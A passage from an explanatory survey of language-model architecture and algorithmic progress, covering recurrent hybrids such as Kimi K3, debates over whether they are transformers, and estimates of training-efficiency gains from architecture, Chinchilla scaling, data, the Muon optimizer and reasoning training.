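The memory savings are easier to measure. *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of SGLang, which is software for running models, lists a cache of 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used latent attention. The smaller cache is still about 30 times the 890 bytes per token of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has no recurrent layers of this kind. Recurrence is therefore a good way to reduce the cache, but not the most effective so far.

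In practice, the recurrent memory isn't quite constant in size either. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the software can reuse the old cache, but it can reuse a recurrent memory only if it saved it at the right point. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM, a common program for running models, saves a copy of K3's memory every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so the copies accumulate as the text gets longer.

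### What is public about closed models

This survey of adoption covers only models with published designs, and these are not the strongest models. Kimi itself ranks K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company has published a layer-by-layer description of its model. OpenAI withheld even the number of weights in its 2023 report on GPT-4. Google has disclosed slightly more. In 2024 it described Gemini 1.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer, but it did not give the details of the model's attention. OpenAI did publish the design of gpt-oss, a family of open models from 2025 that alternates full attention with sliding windows, but the design of its main models may differ.

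Outsiders can't infer much about the architecture of closed models from how they behave. For example, a model could handle a million-token context with either DeepSeek's compressed attention or Kimi's recurrence. The leading closed models could be ordinary transformers, hybrids or something else, so claims that "all frontier models are transformers" go beyond the public evidence.

### Looped and diffusion language models

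Looped models and diffusion language models also depart from the standard decoder. A looped model passes each token through the same group of layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. It remains within TC0 if the number of loops is fixed, but this limit no longer applies if the number grows with the length of the text. Loops can also multiply the KV cache, which *BeNice!* (2026) addresses by sharing keys and values. A diffusion language model starts with a masked or scrambled passage and fills in many tokens at once over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Its network is usually still a transformer, but without the mask that hides later tokens. Diffusion therefore mainly changes training and generation, while looping changes the network's computation. Neither has yet replaced the standard decoder among the leading open models.

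### Whether Kimi K3 is a transformer

The answer depends on which feature of the 2017 design counts as essential.

| A transformer is a network that ... | GPT-2 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses attention without recurrence or convolution | yes | no | no |
| uses softmax attention in most of its layers | yes | no | no |
| has at least one layer that attends to the whole text | yes | yes | no |
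| alternates between mixing tokens and processing each one, with residual connections | yes | yes | yes |

The first definition is closest to that of Vaswani and colleagues, who presented the transformer as a network without recurrence or convolution. K3 brings back both, because its recurrent KDA layers also apply short convolutions, which combine each token with the few before it. The last definition matches common usage better. For example, *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* calls all 93 layers of K3 "Transformer layers", although 69 are recurrent.

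If that usage is right and only the arrangement of the blocks matters, a network with no attention at all would also be a transformer, including modern versions of the LSTM that use the same kind of block. Counting linear attention as attention because it uses queries, keys and values would also erase the distinction that made the transformer new, since the matrix memory of those LSTMs works in almost the same way. "Hybrid" seems the more accurate word for K3, because it inherits most of its structure from the transformer but doesn't use the transformer's main operation in most of its layers.

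### Recurrent hybrids under the five tests

Hybrid models do best on the replacement test, at least if the transformer's organizing idea is attention over all earlier tokens, because they replace most of that attention with recurrent layers. No change to position encoding, normalization or feed-forward layers goes as far. In Henderson and Clark's terms, however, the switch to recurrent layers is still a modular change.

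Recurrent layers are also the only major change since 2017 that can pass the expressivity test, but not all of them do. A delta-rule layer that allows β up to 2 can track shuffles that a transformer of fixed depth can't, unless TC0 equals NC1. Standard KDA doesn't allow β that high, and it failed the shuffling experiments. Olmo Hybrid therefore has a stronger claim than K3 to being a fundamental change by this test, even though K3 has about 400 times as many weights and is far more capable.

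Siems and colleagues found that their KDA models had a lower loss than transformers at every size they tried. The lead showed no sign of reversing as they trained on more data per weight, but there were slight signs that it was shrinking, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew.

Recurrence gives a model a long context with much less computation than full attention. DeepSeek reaches the same context length without recurrence, so recurrence isn't necessary for that purpose.

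The removal test favours attention over recurrent layers, because DeepSeek and MiniMax do without recurrent layers but no leading open model has done without attention. Even K3.1 Pro keeps 24 layers that can look up individual earlier tokens. A model without such layers can be much worse at extracting facts, as the drop from 64.8 to 30.4 shows.

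## How much training efficiency came from architecture

Researchers have measured hybrids, attention residuals and mixture-of-experts layers against different baselines, so their results are hard to combine. Compute-equivalent gain puts them on a common scale. It is the factor by which a change reduces the training computation needed to reach the same performance. In the most detailed reconstruction so far, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a gain of about 350 at 2023 training budgets, and the later architectural changes it covers give a combined gain of about 2.6. Both figures rest on long extrapolations or borrowed estimates.

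### A gain that changes with scale

The gain from a change might be 3 for small models and 40 for large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function f of the old method's computation C. The old method with C FLOP and the new method with C/f(C) FLOP reach the same loss. For the power laws used in the scaling test, A · C^(−α) for the old method and B · C^(−β) for the new one, this gives

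f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If f varies with C, the change is scale-dependent, and a single number for its gain means little without the computation it applies to.

The measure counts only reductions in the arithmetic needed to reach a given loss in pretraining, so a gain of 1 means no reduction. FlashAttention scores 1 because it saves time and memory traffic rather than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise gives multi-query attention a training gain of 1, compared with 10 to 50 for the transformer at large scale. A gain near 1 therefore doesn't show that a change was unimportant. None of these figures include LoRA, because it applies to fine-tuning.

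### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. All had published or newly measured losses on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two standard collections of English text. The team fitted a formula in which progress makes each weight and each token of data go further every year:

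L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model with the same N and D, the exponential terms account for the difference. In the preferred version of the formula, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

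Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical computation grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Later papers usually cite the 22,000 figure as covering 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called their extrapolation naive. No comparison in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold, and they warned that some innovations might help only large models. They also couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

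"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the transformer improved training efficiency by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But the paper's formula multiplied every transformer's loss by the same factor, which left little room for a gain that grows with scale. Some alternative versions, in which the scaling slopes changed over time, fitted the data nearly as well as the preferred one. The historical data alone are therefore not enough to tell whether progress came from a steady flow of inventions or from a few that became more valuable as models grew.

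*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a different objection. The formula treats all developers in the same year as having equally good algorithms, but some are ahead of others and choose their budgets accordingly. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' gains to data and underestimates progress. If they use less data because they can compete without it, the fit overestimates progress. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in a case of the second.

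The bias could be large. In controlled experiments, the exponent β for data is about 0.37, but the historical fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is b/β, so a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Applying this correction literally would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Whitfill presented the factor of nine only as a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data.

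Developers seem to differ a great deal in training efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates separate effects for companies and individual models, and attributes only a 7.5- to 11-fold efficiency gain to progress that all developers shared. By comparison, the training computation of the top models in its data rose almost 5,000-fold.

### Removing one component at a time

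Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides which model gets which algorithm and how much computation. Gundlach and colleagues started with a 3.6-million-weight transformer built from current standard components. They replaced one component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
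|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each sublayer | RMSNorm after each sublayer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| RoPE | sinusoids | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GELU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | layer normalization, in the same place | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | other common schedules | under 1.05 |

The gain from RoPE lies between two earlier estimates, EleutherAI's 10 to 30% and a later one of 70%. All these models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and Gundlach and colleagues expect RoPE's benefit to depend on text length.

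They then built a "retro" transformer, similar to the 2017 design, by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. Multiplying the individual gains also overestimated the modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM, giving 21.7 times when the measured gain was 7.9.

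Gundlach and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the old transformer components working better with each other than with modern ones. Swapping a single old component into a modern model therefore makes its replacement look more important than it was. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Dividing the combined gain of 1.33 in proportion to the logarithms of the separate gains makes RoPE's share only about 9%.

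The size of the shortfall is uncertain, however. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. When the team instead compared individual training runs, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, much closer to 3.55.

### The growing gap to the LSTM

To find out which gains grow with scale, the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the lowest achievable loss, from each model's loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of computation.

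| Network | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate as computation increases, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the modern one's advantage as constant. If the small difference in slope is real, the gain from the four changes would roughly double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP. The LSTM falls behind much faster because its slope is much flatter. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation almost doubles the transformer's advantage.

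The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. This roughly agrees with an earlier translation experiment, cited by Ho and colleagues, in which a transformer needed 61 times less computation than a recurrent system from 2014. Ho and colleagues' own statistical estimate, however, was much lower.

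The original transformer therefore passes the scaling test, while the standard refinements of the following years either fail it or pass by too small a margin for these experiments to detect.

### Chinchilla scaling

The other large gain that grows with scale came from dividing the training budget better between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion.

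They fitted the loss with a floor, a term for limited size and a term for limited data:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

To test their rule, the researchers trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model from the same company. The table applies the formula to both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
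| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per weight | 1.1 | 20 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total, including the floor | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was so large that making it four times smaller would have raised its loss only slightly. Most of its avoidable loss came from training on too little data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks, scoring more than 7 points higher on MMLU, and took less compute to run.

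Minimizing the formula at a fixed budget of C = 6ND makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are equal, both grow with the square root of the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives this as the reason the best ratio stays nearly constant, at about 20 tokens per weight. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups' experiments also found equal growth, although one found that models need fewer tokens per weight when the data is better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers now deliberately go far above 20 because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use.

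Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. A model stopped partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so their results understated how well short runs can do. Most of their models were also small, and they left the embedding weights out of their parameter counts.

Chinchilla scaling is a training change, but it is scale-dependent. By Kaplan's rule, a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP gets about 23 tokens per weight, which is close to the best ratio. One trained with 10²³ gets about a third of a token per weight. Gundlach and colleagues derive the resulting gain from the loss formula:

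| Training computation in FLOP | Gain from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

Experiments at the scale where Kaplan's rule was nearly right could not have shown much benefit from replacing it. The replacement follows the best possible loss curve, while Kaplan's rule drifts away from it. With the transformer, by contrast, the slope of the loss simply becomes steeper.

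These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule, but Gundlach and colleagues admit that for many models, nobody outside the companies knows whether they did. Gopher was trained on 1.1 tokens per weight, several times more than the rule prescribes for its compute budget. By the same loss formula, the gain from correcting Gopher was about 4x, compared with about 13x for a model that had followed the rule exactly. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 2x to 4x for the largest models.

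### The reconstructed total

Gundlach and colleagues extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and multiplied the gains.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

The 2.6 is the product of the 1.3 measured for the modern components and a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers. The team took the factor of 2 from other papers because such layers are hard to train at small sizes. They left out better tokenizers (about 1.7) and better data (up to 3) as too uncertain. An unexplained factor of 6.5 remains between their total and Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

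Architecture accounts for more than four fifths of the reconstructed progress, but nearly all of that came from the transformer itself. Training efficiency has improved about tenfold since 2017, mostly through Chinchilla scaling, which did not change the architecture. This is the best quantitative support for the view that developers have been refining one design, at least for training efficiency up to 2023.

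In an earlier version of the paper, a 2026 conference abstract, Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. Recent work such as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses that number. The share attributed to scale-dependent changes was nearly the same in that version.

Training efficiency improved far less for small models than for large ones. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the gains together come to a factor of 76, even with generous estimates for data and tokenizers. A university group training small models therefore got only a small part of the efficiency gains that a large company did.

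### Progress of 63% a year, or none

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the reference. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes only the budget, which grows about fourfold annually, as the budgets of notable models have. How fast are its algorithms improving?

Compared with LSTMs, the gain grows by about 63% a year, because LSTMs do relatively worse as the models get larger. After ten years it would be about 130 times its starting value. Compared with dense transformers, the gain stays at a factor of 2 throughout, if one accepts a constant factor for mixture-of-experts. Both calculations describe the same series of models, with no new inventions after the first year.

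A trend measured against an old baseline can therefore continue indefinitely without any improvement on current models. A few scale-dependent inventions could also have produced the eight-month halving time, without a regular stream of new ones, because budgets grew at a fairly regular exponential rate over the period.

The historical data includes small and large models from the same years, so a defender of the original estimate could argue that a statistical fit should in principle show whether later models were better than earlier ones with the same budget. But budgets rose over time, which Ho and colleagues list as a reason the effects of budget and date are hard to separate.

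*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales but questions the cause. Researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their budgets to grow. With fixed budgets, they might have found algorithms that improve small models more.

### How much the extrapolation can bear

All the models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and the runs took about three days on eight processors. Applying the results to 2023 training budgets means extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Straight lines on a logarithmic plot fit the results very well over the short range tested, but the trend could still bend at larger budgets.

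Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That calculation keeps the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the team has measurements. Without this constraint, the range is from 17 to more than 2 million, but many of those curves would contradict the experiments. The team replies that the scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in either case. This consistency supports their claim about where progress came from much better than it supports the figure of 3,360.

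The gain also depends on which network's training budget is held fixed. Based on the published fits, a modern transformer needs about 360 times less computation to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, while an LSTM would need roughly 3,600 times more computation to match a transformer trained with that budget. Both are legitimate definitions of the gain at "2023 scale". The second figure is ten times larger because it compares the networks at a much lower loss.

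The LSTM may also have been disadvantaged. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer design and tuned mainly its learning rate. The LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could attend to all 128. They answer that two layers did worse than one, that their settings follow a careful pre-transformer study, and that removing dropout, a technique against memorization, improved the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Their exponent for transformers also agrees with other groups' results. But they found very little research on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that an extensive search might find settings with a steeper slope.

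*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, reaches a lower loss than transformers for the same training computation. The comparison in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* excludes such designs because it measures what the transformer added to the methods of its time. The factor of 352 is therefore relative to a particular old network and doesn't show that attention is hundreds of times better than recurrence.

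The gain of 2 assigned to mixture-of-experts layers may instead be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two scaling studies in which the gain from these layers grows with computation. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰. A comment on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's summary of its work, adds that a study will underestimate the gain unless it gives the dense and the mixture-of-experts model the best size and amount of data for each. With a gain of 7 instead of 2, the total would rise to about 12,000, and the architectural changes since 2017 would account for a factor of 9 instead of 2.6. Because the published evidence conflicts, the size of this gain is the largest uncertainty about what architecture has contributed since the transformer.

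The accounting stops in 2023, so it leaves out latent attention in DeepSeek's models, the recurrent hybrids, the new residual paths and the Muon optimizer. One of the paper's authors replied to a critic that the team considers several of these developments important but set out to explain an estimate that also ends in 2023. Kimi's researchers measured a gain of about 1.25 for attention residuals, which suggests that individual refinements are still modest, but nobody has published an experiment that combines the designs of 2026.

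Ho assessed the paper for Epoch AI in early 2026, using the figures from its first version, and was mostly persuaded even though it undercut his own earlier estimate. He described the method as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude and wanted the experiments repeated at larger scale. But he found the argument about scale plausible and accepted that Whitfill's objection might be devastating for the older work. The size of the numbers troubled him. His best guess for all progress in training, including data and post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That would mean a gain of about a million over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, and the two models don't look different enough to explain it. He suspects that better data supplied much of the difference. A 2026 experiment comparing data with model recipes has since tested this.

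### The dispute over a factor of four a year

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a much higher estimate than the ablations would suggest. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", most of them about 1.2x, some about 2x, and a few about 10x. A 2020 paper by his team had put algorithmic progress at 1.68x a year, and he guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4x.

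Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this can't describe the core learning algorithm, by which he means the architecture, the optimizer and similar parts. Excluding the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, he estimates that changes to the core algorithm have raised training efficiency by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts layers, less than 1.5 for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for those they didn't. He raised his overall estimate from an initial 3 to 5 after readers listed newer techniques that the ablations had not covered.

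A fourfold gain every year for seven years would multiply to about 16,000-fold. One reader pointed out that Amodei gave fourfold only as the current rate. Byrnes accepted the correction but thinks the essay still implies a total gain of at least 3,000-fold, since three tenfold gains would already multiply to 1,000-fold.

He suspects double counting. Suppose a company's processors run at 60% of their theoretical speed, but when it buys more of them, the extra communication between them lowers this to 40%. If its engineers restore the 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But anyone who also counts the new processors at full value has counted the same improvement twice. Something similar happens when a new chip supports lower-precision arithmetic and engineers adapt the training software to use it. The gain should be counted only once, under either hardware or algorithms.

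Published figures fit the first example. A reader of the post collected reports of large training runs from 2019 to 2025. Processor use in those runs ranged from about 30% to 55% and did not rise steadily over time. Software engineers did a lot of work in those years, but much of it went into keeping efficiency from falling as clusters grew.

Amodei's wording suggests that the two estimates measure different things. He defines a multiplier by cost, such as reaching a given score on coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, and writes that running a model more efficiently on the hardware also shifts the curve. He says the older rate of 1.68 left out efficiency and hardware, so the newer one may include them. A fourfold yearly drop in cost could then be compatible with a much smaller gain from architecture.

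Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In early 2026, a project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, software optimization 2.5 and the learning algorithm 5. This split is rough and untested, but most of the saving could have come from outside the network.

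Amodei knows of methods that Anthropic and its competitors have never published, while Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. An outsider's count could therefore miss important inventions. But Amodei doesn't list the changes or give a separate figure for architecture, so his estimate can't show that architecture has contributed more than the published experiments suggest. Byrnes has better evidence on architecture, but his limit of 10 assumes that mixture-of-experts layers add a factor of 3 at most. If those layers added a factor of 7 or 20 and his other allowances stayed the same, the total would be well above 10.

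## What came from data, training methods and longer reasoning

Ho suspected that better data explains much of the progress that architecture does not. In September 2026, researchers tested this by training small models with seven model recipes and seven datasets, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget, newer data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

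### Old recipes on new data

A recipe here means almost everything about building and training a model except the data. The recipes range from GPT-2's, the oldest, to that of OLMo-2, a newer open model. The changes between those two include RoPE, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and normalized queries and keys, but also better optimizer settings, learning-rate schedules and starting weights, so the factor of 3.7 doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone.

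The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger web crawl and keeps the pages that a classifier predicts will help a model most.

Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so the researchers scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests that are mostly multiple choice. They looked for the best model size at each of several compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every model had the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. They calculated gains by finding the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or dataset matched the score an older one reached at a given budget.

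The effects of data and recipe were mostly independent, so new data helped old recipes about as much as new ones. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variance in scores. The rest is interaction and noise, which can't be separated because each combination had only one run at that budget.

However, gains that add up in test points do not necessarily multiply as savings. Multiplying the two separate gains would give a 44-fold saving, but changing the recipe and data together gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined components.

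The models were also very small. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million weights on 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more text than that, so the experiment mainly measured the quality of the newer datasets rather than their size. A larger model would have to repeat OpenWebText many times, which would increase the advantage of newer data. But strict filtering probably helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. So the gain from data could grow or shrink at larger scale.

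The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its scientific papers, code and patents help little with everyday English questions. A coding test might have ranked the datasets differently.

### Making larger runs possible

The researchers' main caution is that better methods may matter more for letting developers use more computation than for saving it. As developers add weights, processors and longer contexts, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out and training can become impractically slow. Much model research has tried to solve these problems. Mixture-of-experts layers, sparse attention, FlashAttention and better placement of normalization all help, but small training runs rarely encounter the problems in the first place.

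Compute-equivalent gain is poorly suited to measuring this benefit. If an old recipe diverges at 10²⁵ FLOP, more computation won't make it match a new recipe that trains successfully, so the gain has no finite value. If a smaller KV cache makes a million-token context practical, a test on 2,048 tokens won't measure that improvement. OLMo-2 is also a dense model, so the comparison leaves out mixture-of-experts layers, which may have saved more training computation than any other architectural change since the transformer.

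The experiment therefore shows that data contributed more than recipes to the efficiency of small models. It doesn't show that data contributed more to progress as a whole, or that the leading models of 2026 could have used GPT-2's design.

GPT-2's design did scale a long way, though. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with nearly the same architecture, apart from sparser attention in some layers, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 30,000 times the largest amount of compute in the experiment. Later changes probably mattered more for training with more compute than GPT-3, handling long contexts and reducing the cost of running models. The caution is a good reason not to treat 3.7 as the full value of model research, but we can't use it to estimate how much larger that value is.

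### Other evidence for data

Ho says the best argument that data is the main driver comes from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher. As Epoch AI summarizes his argument, developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text, tailored to the tasks they want models to do. They also spend billions of dollars on it. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

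Qwen3 and Llama 2 illustrate the argument, because they have similar architectures but Qwen3 performs far better. But Qwen3 also trained on many more tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can save even more. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT itself. Ho isn't sure that data explains enough, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very rapid progress.

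A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that Gopher, a model from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of the computation. The reader saw no algorithm in Gopher's paper that obviously explained this. Byrnes suggested Gopher's training data as the explanation, since it included about 20 times as much text from books, but he accepted that better-tuned settings could also be the reason.

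Byrnes also gives data the largest share in his rough breakdown of the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. His factors of 8 for data and 5 for the learning algorithm multiply to 40, close to the 44 from the experiment, but he offered them only as an illustration, so the agreement is weak evidence. The comparison with GPT-2 also favours data, because it uses tests of reasoning and knowledge, and the cheaper model was trained on selected educational pages.

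### From Adam to Muon

The optimizer is a part of the recipe that has changed a great deal since 2024. Adam and its standard variant, AdamW, scale each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, and ignore the fact that the weights form a matrix. Muon works on the whole matrix. It keeps a running average G of the gradients, which one can write as a sum of perpendicular rank-1 components with sizes σ, and sets all those sizes to 1:

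G = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ becomes Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

If G has two components of sizes 10 and 0.1, Muon moves the weights equally far in both directions instead of 100 times further in the first. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Muon also uses half as much optimizer memory as Adam, because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

O'Neill and colleagues summarize earlier evidence that pretraining with Muon takes about half as much computation as with AdamW. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon.

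Switching to the Muon optimizer can lower a model's loss more than changing its architecture. In the small model of *IMU-1* (2026), all the architectural changes together lowered the training loss from 3.297 to 3.250, and switching from AdamW to a variant of Muon then lowered it to 3.156. If loss is proportional to computation to the power of −0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues estimated, the architectural changes would be worth about 1.3 times the computation and the new optimizer about 1.8 times.

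Fewer training steps don't always mean less training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), AdamW beat Muon on two small language models when compared by training time, and Muon's calculations took up more than half of its training time. That share should be smaller in large runs, where each update covers many more tokens.

### How reinforcement learning produced reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Ordinary language models already did better when a prompt told them to think step by step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that even prompts whose examples contain wrong steps can help. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model trained extensively with reinforcement learning to reason this way.

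In a simple version of the method, the model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Each attempt i gets a score r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The optimizer then changes the weights in the direction

Σ (rᵢ − average r) · ∇ log p(attempt i)

where p is the probability the model gives to the whole attempt. If one attempt in four is right, the average is 0.25. The update makes the tokens of the right attempt more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and those of each wrong attempt less likely, with a strength of 0.25. Over many problems, the model learns to write steps that lead to correct answers, and nobody has to supply those steps.

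None of this requires a new type of layer. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from V3 and kept its architecture. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of o1, so R1 is the better evidence.

Later gains haven't always required new training algorithms either. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that the model's post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation". DeepSeek used fine-tuning on sample answers, reinforcement learning and distillation, all with methods it had already used for V4. The change was in the data, which included automatically generated tasks and environments for agents. This applies only to post-training, because DeepSeek also substantially redesigned the model's attention.

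Such gains are hard to attribute to either data or algorithms. One reader disagreed with Byrnes, arguing that the practice problems would be useless without reinforcement learning and that an algorithm produces the synthetic data in the first place. Byrnes considers reinforcement learning important but doesn't try to express its effect as an efficiency gain.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining computation to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate how much pretraining computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA-Diamond, they estimated that it would have needed about 9 times as much as it used. Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

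Part of this gain comes from using more computation after training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. For a tenfold total gain, each would contribute a factor of about 3, since the two factors multiply. To get this split, they assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

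Epoch AI suggests the gain from reasoning is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. This is doubtful at large scale, where Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 352, though that figure is for loss, not test scores. The benefit of reasoning also depends heavily on the task. It was large for competition mathematics, but there was little improvement on a benchmark for identifying where a photograph was taken, and essentially none on about a tenth of the benchmarks.

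### What intermediate steps let a transformer compute

A chain of thought also lets a transformer compute functions that it probably can't compute in a single pass. Each token the model generates becomes input to another pass through its layers, so each pass can build on the result of the previous one.

A model can track five cups through n shuffles in n tokens by writing the cups' current arrangement after each shuffle. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so each can have its own token. To find the next arrangement, the model only has to look up the last arrangement and the next shuffle and combine them, which a shallow network can do from a stored table.

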